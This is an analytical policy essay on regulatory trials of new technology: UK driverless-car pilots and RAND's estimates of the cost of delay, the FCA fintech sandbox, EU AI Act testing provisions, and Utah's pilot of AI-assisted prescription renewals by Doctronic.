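Running cars without a driver requires several approvals. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a company needs a special order exempting its cars from rules they cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended. The government must also list the cars as able to drive themselves. To carry passengers in London, the company also needs a permit, which TfL can block by refusing consent. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee complained in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that TfL had given no date for publishing its guidance on consent.

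These pilots could begin before most of the Act applies. The no-blame inspectors may investigate only incidents connected with authorized vehicles, and no vehicle can be authorized yet. If a pilot car hurts someone in early 2027, Britain may therefore lack its specialist investigators when they could learn the most from a new service. In 2024 the government also dropped plans for a branch to investigate road crashes in general, as Opperman (2024) confirmed in *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport*. A new investigation branch appeared in the January 2026 road safety strategy, according to Whitaker (2026) in *The New Road Safety Strategy*.

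The pilots do have strict reporting conditions, and a company that breaks them could lose its special order. Companies must notify the government within 24 hours of learning about the most urgent kinds of incident and submit fuller reports on others within 30 days. The government expects reportable events to include traffic infractions as well as collisions, so it should learn about a car that breaks the law without hitting anything. American regulators often learned of such cases from passengers' videos or the news.

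### What waiting might cost

While Britain wrote its law, people continued to die in crashes that driverless cars might have prevented. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many deaths such a delay could cause in the United States. It compares policies that allow automated cars into general use once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

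In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars arrive, spread and improve. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were similar, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

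A much simpler model shows where numbers like these come from. Let D be the yearly deaths if humans did all the driving, s the share of miles that automated cars drive, and g the fraction by which they cut deaths per mile. Then

yearly deaths = D × (1 − s × g)

Waiting to launch automated cars can save lives only if it leads to safer cars or faster adoption later. Otherwise, launching early means at least as many automated miles, in cars at least as safe.

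The totals are large because a late start can delay everything that follows. Suppose automated cars eventually drive 60% of miles and are 80% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. At that level, the cars would save about 17,000 lives a year, so starting a year late would lead to about 17,000 more deaths over the long run. Hardly any of those deaths would occur in the first few years, when the cars were still rare. If a country that started late caught up quickly, it would avoid most of them.

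The model also gives only limited support to permissive rules, because even the 10% policy requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, estimating a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles of driving. RAND's comparison does not cover a policy like Arizona's, which let companies test without showing that their cars were any safer than human drivers.

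### Does early use make the cars safer?

RAND assumes that cars put on the road sooner will improve sooner. American experience partly supports this. Waymo tested for months, but its cars' failures at freeway lane closures appeared only after they began carrying passengers.

Driving more miles can reveal faults, but it does not guarantee a safer car. Waymo's fixes for the lane closures did not solve the problem, and a software update introduced the fault behind many of its school-bus violations. Its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has also barely grown since its first few million driverless miles. Expanding into new cities may hide some improvement, but the steady figure is poor evidence that mass deployment made the cars much safer.

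Companies can also learn many of the lessons with a safety driver aboard. Suppose Uber and Wayve's 15 cars average 10 mph for 12 hours a day. In a year they would cover about 660,000 miles, enough for a 95% chance of encountering any given fault that occurs at least once every 220,000 miles. The safety driver could prevent most of the resulting crashes, if the company keeps that driver more alert than Uber did in Tempe. Supervised driving teaches much less about what happens when nobody is there to help, such as how a car behaves after hitting someone or how long a stranded passenger waits.

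### Will the public put up with the accidents?

RAND's result also depends on early accidents not turning people against the technology. Suppose waiting for safer cars delays driverless service by five years, while launching early risks a scandal that delays it by ten. Each year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths, so launching early is better if the chance of a scandal is below one-half.

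Actual setbacks have been much shorter than ten years, at least for the technology as a whole. Uber left Tempe and Cruise lost its business after bad crashes, but Waymo kept growing in Phoenix and San Francisco. China's freeze on new permits after the Wuhan outage lasted about three months.

But nobody has tried a large-scale launch of cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. If such cars drove a fifth of American miles, their crashes would kill about 6,300 people a year, about 700 fewer than human drivers would. One death and one dragging were enough to close two companies' programs, so it would be rash to assume that the public would accept thousands of deaths because the cars had saved 700 lives.

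The Department for Transport cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support for driverless cars. The department still rejected a higher standard, arguing that no one had defined one and that extra requirements would delay the cars and their safety benefits. Britain has therefore accepted part of the argument against delay, even though it still had no driverless passenger service in October 2026.

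### Learning from other countries' tests

Britain has drawn on foreign experience. The department bases its case for its standard partly on Waymo's crash record and insurance claims in America. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee now wants TfL to require clear plans for sharing data and working with emergency services.

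The pilot rules address several problems that had already occurred abroad. An operator must plan how emergency crews can stop a car from moving and free trapped passengers, and how its control center would cope with a power failure. It must also show what happens when the connection to remote staff fails. The department published the rules on the day of the Wuhan outage, so the outage can't have prompted this last requirement.

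A country that allows driverless cars later can learn from earlier failures elsewhere only if their causes are made public. British engineers can read why Uber's car failed in Tempe, but not why Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. The Act may help a little, because the regulator can demand information to check that an authorized car still meets the standard, and a foreign crash involving the same software would seem relevant. The regulator can also collect information for a foreign regulator that asks for it. But these powers apply only to companies that Britain regulates.

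Britain could cite a driverless crash record and question a former San Francisco official only because other places had allowed driverless cars first. Supervised trials and test tracks can expose many faults, but some place had to be the first to allow empty cars on its roads to find the rest. Going first did not require lax rules, since Waymo has driven more miles in California, where the rules are not lax, than in any other state. Even so, the committee remains unconvinced that safety results from American cities will hold on London's more complex roads, and only driving in London can settle that.

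## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and under the EU's AI Act

Uber and Wayve began their paid rides in London under a cap of 15 cars and a one-year limit. Britain's financial regulator had been setting similar limits since 2016, when it opened the world's first regulatory sandbox, where selected firms try a product on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. The European Union now requires its members to set them up for AI.

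In principle, a sandbox is better suited to learning about safety than most of the regimes for driverless cars, because the regulator sees the plan before the test, follows the test as it runs and gets a report at the end. It is harder to tell whether regulators have learned much about danger this way, because the best studies of the British sandbox measured how firms grew and how much money they raised.

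### How the British sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran its sandbox in two rounds a year. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entry. A firm had to carry out or support financial business in Britain, offer something genuinely new, show a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox in order to test, and be ready to start. In the first year, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Nine of the accepted firms never tested, some because they could not sign up a partner they needed.

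Each firm got a case officer, who helped design the test and choose safeguards. Most start-ups also got a restricted authorization, a license that covered only the activities and volumes in their test plan. The FCA could waive some rules or promise not to take enforcement action, but it used restricted authorization most. So the sandbox mostly gave firms a limited license and a lot of advice, and the underlying law stayed in place. Some would-be insurers, for example, couldn't meet the ordinary requirements for an insurer, even for a small test.

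The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* suggest that each test last three to six months and be strictly limited in size. Every plan needed a risk assessment, measures of success and an exit strategy, and every firm wrote a final report. Ordinary consumers were not supposed to bear the risk. They could complain to the firm and then to the financial ombudsman, and could claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm failed. But the standards list disclosure to consumers only as an extra safeguard that might be necessary, so some may not have known they were part of a test.

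### What the tests could find

Several firms tested robo-advice, in which software advises customers on what to do with their money. The FCA usually had qualified advisers check the software's output. In one test, an adviser was present and could correct the advice before the customer received it. In another, customers got their report immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable.

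These advisers did the job of a safety driver, but theirs was much easier because they could take their time, while an attentive driver in Tempe would have had a few seconds. Each correction they made was a kind of disengagement. The FCA's report doesn't include a count of these corrections, which would have shown how often the software gave bad advice on its own.

The report is more informative about firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad. One firm moved pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. But the tests also showed that digital currencies changed in value, transfers took an unpredictable time, and an exchange was not always available. The FCA made many of these firms guarantee full refunds for lost money. It then published these hazards without naming the firms, so a competitor could at least learn what to look for.

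Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the owner 95% of its value without interest. The FCA required the firm to hold extra capital to cover those loans. That was sensible, because a falling housing market could make many sales fail at once, much as one fault seems to have stopped many of Baidu's cars at once in Wuhan. A few months of testing in a good market would not have revealed that risk.

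Small tests have the same statistical limits as short road tests of self-driving cars. If a firm tries a product on 500 customers, it has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one customer in 167, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing. If the firm later signs up a million customers, that fault will harm about 100 of them.

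Financial harm can also take years to appear. A car crash is obvious at once, but a customer may not discover for 20 years that their pension is unsuitable. The sandbox is therefore best at finding common faults that appear quickly, and the FCA still needs complaints and ordinary supervision to catch the rest.

### What the evaluations measured

The FCA's own figures look good. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving toward a wider launch, and around a third had substantially changed their business model because of what they learned. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that about 80% of the firms that tested successfully were still operating. Firms that went through the FCA's innovation program also got licenses about 40% faster than usual.

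None of these figures has a proper comparison group, and the survival rate leaves out firms whose tests failed. The FCA acknowledged part of this and planned to collect more data to compare the firms it helped with similar firms it hadn't.

Two academic studies made that comparison. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used funding records for British financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted firms in five groups at different dates, so the study compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Entry led to about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 per firm, and made a firm 50% more likely to raise any. Comparing sandbox firms with outsiders of similar age, location and industry gave almost the same result.

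Investors seem to have rewarded admission more than test results. The increase was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when a six-month test would still have been running. It was also larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission certifies a firm's quality and that the FCA's guidance lowers the cost of dealing with regulation.

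Hellmann and colleagues are more doubtful that the sandbox itself helped its participants. They compared each sandbox firm with one that started in the same industry and year, giving 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms did better than their matches, but they did not do significantly better after the sandbox than before it, so the FCA may simply have picked stronger firms.

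The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Hellmann and colleagues followed fundraising for up to three years before and after entry, and with only 38 pairs they could easily have missed a rise concentrated in two quarters. If they are right about selection, though, the FCA's 80% survival rate is weaker evidence of the sandbox's effect than it seems.

Their clearer finding is that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money. One explanation is that rivals can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. When the first regulated crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms could expect similar treatment. But the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. The researchers controlled for some differences, but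 the FCA did not admit firms at random.

Neither study measured harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues say sandboxes were too new in 2020 to judge their effects on consumers or financial stability. More funding is a poor substitute for measuring harm, since investors can profit from a product that is bad for its users. A better study would compare complaints or compensation claims per customer between sandbox products and similar products launched without a test, as Swiss Re did with insurance claims against Waymo.

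Some tests did measure what happened to customers. In one, people using a new savings tool saved significantly more than a comparable control group, so a sandbox can produce evidence about consumers as well as firms, although this example concerned a benefit rather than a harm.

The effect on rules is also hard to trace. The FCA says it uses test results in its policy and supervision, but its first-year report doesn't name a rule that changed because of a test. The FCA later published guidance on digital currencies and the technology behind them, which sandbox firms had used heavily. The tests may well have contributed to that guidance, but the FCA was also consulting the industry and working with the Treasury and the Bank of England at the time.

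### Which parts of the EU law apply now

The EU's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company can test such a system on people before selling it, either inside a national sandbox or outside one under separate conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for both routes and several deadlines in July 2026.

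| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests outside a sandbox (Article 60) | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| Tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery (Article 60a) | Available where a country adopts its own framework |
| National sandboxes (Article 57) | Must be running by August 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
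| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Apply from August 2, 2028 |

Accounts written before the amendment give different dates. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the sandbox deadline in August 2026, which was correct until Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it by a year. The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, but not the testing rules. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 took effect in August 2026.

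Because of this order of events, companies may face more requirements under the AI Act for testing a hiring tool than for launching it until December 2027. A company that calls its first use of the tool a test needs approval and the applicants' consent under Article 60. If it calls the same use a launch, it appears to need neither under the Act, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Those requirements may never apply to the launched tool if its design doesn't change significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. Data protection and discrimination law apply in either case.

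### Inside a sandbox

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox for AI or join another country's. A company that chooses to enter agrees on a plan with the national authority. The plan can include tests in real conditions, and the authority advises the company on risks and how to comply. If a significant risk emerges that the company cannot reduce effectively, the authority can suspend or end the test.

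The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act. This is probably the most useful provision for learning about safety, because it lets a company show the regulator a failing system without risking a fine. Cruise, by comparison, had a strong motive to show California's regulators a video without describing what was in it.

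Access to data is another reason to join a sandbox. Under Article 59 (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a company building AI for certain public purposes, such as health care and transport safety, can reuse personal data lawfully collected for another reason. The company has to show that anonymous or synthetic data would not work, and it cannot use the results to make decisions about the people whose data it reuses.

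At the end of the test, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what resulted. Officials who later assess the system must take this report "positively into account", so the company has a commercial reason to finish the test. The arrangement also puts some pressure on the authority, because it spends months advising the company and then writes the report that speeds the product to market. If the authority missed a hazard during the test, it would be unlikely to notice it when writing the report.

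### Testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a company run its own test of a high-risk system for up to six months, and for another six if it explains to the authority why it needs more time. The company must first submit a plan for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out.

Approval by silence is risky at the moment. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements partly because countries had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. An understaffed authority could approve a test by default because nobody had time to read the plan.

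People in the test are much better protected than people on an American street. Suppose a company tests software that ranks job applicants. It must tell each applicant what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have the software's ranking disregarded. It must get applicants' consent in advance, and they can refuse or withdraw without penalty. Those who withdraw can have their data deleted. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The software's decisions must also be reversible, so that a wrongful rejection does not have to stand.

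Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved, whose data the police must delete afterward.

Consent protects people, but it can make a test less informative. Applicants who expect software to treat them unfairly may refuse more often than others. If they are right, the test will underestimate the harm, because the remaining participants will mostly be people the software handles well. The company could compare those who agreed with those who refused, at least on basic facts such as age, but Article 60 doesn't require it.

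The company must report any serious incident to the national authority. It must then fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning, and the company is liable for damage, according to Osborne Clarke's text. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. A near miss does not necessarily count, so a similar rule would probably not have covered Waymo's cars driving into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone.

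### Cars and other machines

Article 60 of the EU AI Act originally left out AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Article 60a now lets countries allow tests of these systems, including AI in machinery, if they first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and unlike Article 60, the new article does not treat an authority's silence as approval.

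It also drops the condition that people be able to reverse the system's decisions. This was unavoidable because a collision can't be reversed, but the condition had made tests of software such as hiring tools relatively safe. Each country is left to replace it, in its own framework, with a protection suited to moving machines.

The Act still requires consent from the subject of a test, defined as someone who "participates" in it. A passenger in a robotaxi clearly participates, but a pedestrian crossing the road in front of it probably doesn't in the ordinary sense of the word, so the company could test without asking her. If she did count as a subject, testing on a public street would be close to impossible. The consent rule therefore works well for services that people sign up for but does little for bystanders. Countries that use Article 60a will have to protect bystanders in other ways,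 such as safety drivers and speed limits.

### Who gets to read the results

Much of the knowledge from European tests will stay with the company and one national authority.

| Record | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Exit report from a sandbox | The company; the Commission and the board of national regulators if the company agrees; the public if both company and authority agree |
| Annual report on each sandbox | EU bodies, and the public at least in summary |
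| Serious incident in a test outside a sandbox | The national authority |
| Final results of a test outside a sandbox | The national authority |

A company whose test went badly has a strong reason to keep its exit report private, so the published ones will probably make the technology look better than it is. The annual reports partly correct this, because they must cover incidents and lessons learned, and companies cannot veto them. Their value will depend on detail. An account of which patients a medical system misjudged, and why, could help other companies building something similar far more than a statement that its results were unreliable.

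Article 60, which covers tests outside a sandbox, has no equivalent of the annual report on sandboxes. A company must tell the authority how its test ended, but the article does not require either of them to tell anyone else.

### What has happened so far

Few European AI sandboxes have run long enough to provide many lessons. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, who found that only Spain had one running. Five countries were building theirs, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) sees three obstacles: authorities may lack capacity, they may struggle to coordinate, and companies may not want to take part.

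Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. By December the Spanish AI agency had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. Other companies can use these guidelines, so the lessons reach more people than they would in a private exit report. But the lessons are about meeting legal requirements, and Marcelin's account doesn't describe any hazard that the 12 tests uncovered.

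The new deadline may make sandboxes less useful to the companies that need them soonest. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have only four months to use it before the requirements for hiring tools and similar systems take effect. A company that entered that day for a six-month test, the usual length in Britain's first rounds, would still be testing when the requirements took effect.

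Companies could also choose the least demanding sandbox, Marcelin warns, since each country runs its own. The Commission's detailed rules must make participation in one country's sandbox count equally in all the others, so a lenient authority could ease a product's path across the whole EU. American states, by contrast, can refuse to follow Arizona. The common rules, which the Commission published in draft in December 2025, are meant to prevent large differences between sandboxes, but they can't ensure that every authority has the same number of engineers.

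### Proposals to suspend more rules

Two proposals from 2025 would go further than either the FCA or the EU by suspending laws that hinder AI products. In September, US Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules for two years, and could renew the waiver for up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them.

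Cruz argued that developers need room to test and launch new products without outdated rules holding them back. The consumer group Public Citizen replied that the bill would make public safety optional. The length of the waivers gives the critics a good argument. Six months with a few hundred customers is a test, but a company that sells a product for ten years under a waiver is doing ordinary business under weaker rules. However, a long waiver could reveal slow and rare harms that a British sandbox test would miss, if someone outside the company counted them.

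The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would test AI under supervision in areas such as health care and transport while particular rules were temporarily relaxed, and the government could make a change permanent if the test went well. The government suggested that some protections, including those for safety, consumers and workers, should not be relaxed. Ministers expected the lab to bring useful products to the public sooner. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, responded that lawyers mainly needed clarity about how existing rules apply to AI.

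The Law Society's point fits the evidence from finance, where Cornelli and colleagues found signs that firms gained from guidance and the FCA rarely needed to waive rules. It fits less well where a law forbids what a company wants to try. In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, for example, guidance alone would not have let software do a job that state law reserved for licensed clinicians.

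## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced that it had set aside its rule that only licensed professionals can renew prescriptions, so that Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, could use software to handle renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

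The agreement came from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says such agreements are mainly meant to gather evidence that helps the state decide whether and how to change a rule. Unlike Arizona, which let Uber test without asking for any information in return, Utah gave Doctronic permission in exchange for monthly data, with doctors checking every renewal at first and fewer as the results came in.

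### What the state agreed not to enforce

The contract, signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and is publicly available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state's licensing division promises not to penalize Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize renewals, or doctors for relying on the software when their names appear on those renewals. The contract also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Privacy law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

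Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts believe Doctronic's AI does, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbots, but it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

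The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills, blood pressure drugs and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

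A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients must consent to this process and can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

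| Phase | Patients, under the original agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state approves. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already reported a limit of 250 per drug class in January. The drug list has nine classes, so if the state uses those as its groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

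The drug classes are broad, though. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner, so that class could qualify for lighter oversight based mostly on aspirin renewals. Counting 250 renewals separately for each of the riskier drugs would prevent this.

### The first five months

The state published results in May. Two accounts of them give different rates of agreement between doctors and the software, 91% and 97%, because they measure different things. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor then reviewed those cases,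 and that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

Neither account gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For an imagined 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal; first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal; only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
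| Software recommended renewal; neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Software passed the case on; doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| Software passed the case on; doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better measure. A second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

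All of these reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Doctronic needs good results to move to the next phase. Even honest doctors may come to share their company's view of what counts as a reasonable renewal. The state has begun an independent review.

The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so their agreement shows that the software usually reached the conclusion a doctor would reach from the same answers. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the doctor and the software could agree and both be wrong.

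The terms of Doctronic's pilot set no minimum rate of agreement. Utah's later pilot with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic would have missed the first target on either of its figures.

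About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of. A patient who starts bleeding internally will go to an emergency room, where staff may not know that a chatbot renewed the prescription.

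Doctronic may soon change the software so that it passes on fewer cases needlessly. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state said it welcomed overcaution for now and wasn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic does loosen the software, the renewals that doctors checked under the cautious version will be weaker evidence about the new one, just as a robotaxi's earlier miles are weaker evidence about its safety after a software update.

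### What 250 clean renewals can prove

Even if doctors found nothing wrong with 250 renewals, rare dangers could easily remain. The limits in the table come from the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. A clean renewal is one that causes no serious harm.

| Clean renewals in a row | Highest rate of serious harm still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of having met a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 |
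|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 2% |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 12% |
| 2,250 | 1 in 751 | 20% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

For a blood thinner, serious harm in one of every 83 renewals would be a disaster, and 250 cases without serious harm could barely rule out that rate. Phase 1 provides even less information about outcomes, because a doctor can stop a bad renewal before anyone takes the pills. Like a short road test, it is mainly useful for finding common errors.

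Phase 3 would bring many more renewals but much less checking. If Doctronic renewed 100,000 prescriptions in a year and made a dangerous error in ten of them, doctors who reviewed a random 5% would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they reviewed 10%, the chance would be about 65%, and they would still have to recognize the error. At that stage, the state would learn more about rare harm by following up with patients or matching renewals against hospital admissions than by having doctors reread chats.

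### Staging the dangerous cases

The state could also look for dangerous errors before real patients are involved. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency works at this earlier stage through its AI Airlock, launched in 2024. The program brings developers, health services and regulators together to study difficult questions about medical AI, such as how to catch invented statements in reports written by software. Projects can use simulated cases and old records. Taking part does not give a company approval to sell its product.

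Simulation would suit prescription renewals well because few patients ask for a renewal that would be dangerous. Suppose one in 100 people asking for a blood thinner has developed signs of bleeding, and the software fails to act on those signs one time in ten. Among 250 real patients, only two or three would have signs of bleeding, and the software would have a 78% chance of making no such mistake. If testers instead posed as 250 patients with signs of bleeding, they would see about 25 mistakes without anyone getting hurt.

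A test with staged patients, like a driving simulator, would miss whatever the testers didn't think of, such as a patient confusing two pills or leaving out an embarrassing symptom. Utah would still need a trial with real patients, but it could have run the staged test first.

The main evidence in Doctronic's application was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Renewing a drug for a long-term illness is a different task from urgent care. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

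### The doctors' objection

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer.

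The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and obtained changes to it. The state invited the board to review the data and future proposals, but complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

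The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, since a doctor's approval is what the board wanted. But the state's reply doesn't settle whether the later phases will be safe, and the state could have consulted the board before signing. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for a suspension.

Behind the dispute is a practical question about what the software can know. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has received. It doesn't contain lab results, blood pressure readings or a specialist's note saying that a drug should stop. In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the state considered three options:

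- **Require records:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's health record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Encourage records:** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The state chose to encourage records. Its best argument was that a strict rule could shut out some of the people the trial is most likely to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that ordinary care often falls short of the standard the state's critics had in mind. Busy clinics approve refills from a queue without looking closely at the patient, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's authorization.

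The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and past records matter most in long-term illness. It is less convincing when it argues that requiring records would help less because the drug list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. A few pages later, it proposes testing requirements for four drugs that were on the list. Doctronic would need current lab results on file before releasing refills of three blood thinners, and would have to obtain a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

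Doctronic could test how much the records matter. When a patient does share a record, the software could make its recommendation without it, and a doctor could then read the record and note whether the decision should change. If it should change in one case in 1,000, the board's worry would look exaggerated, but if it should change in one in 20, the state would have a strong reason to require records. The memorandum proposes collecting patients' reasons for declining to share records, which is useful but won't show how often a record would change the decision.

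### Security tests and liability

Outside security testers also tried to make the chatbot misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The state replied that the trial's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that firm limits kept the software from dispensing controlled substances. This reasonably addresses abuse by drug dealers and pranksters, but an ordinary patient who badly wants a refill may also learn which answers get one, without thinking of it as an attack.

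Doctronic's terms of service were another weakness. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's contract had preserved patients' right to sue, so the company was asking patients to give up a right the state had told them they would keep. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. The state now bars companies in its program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

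In March, before the state published any results, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, had criticized the trial's liability terms and its lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. The state had acted on all three criticisms by the end of the summer, so public scrutiny improved the trial considerably. It helped that the contract was public, because outsiders could see what it lacked.

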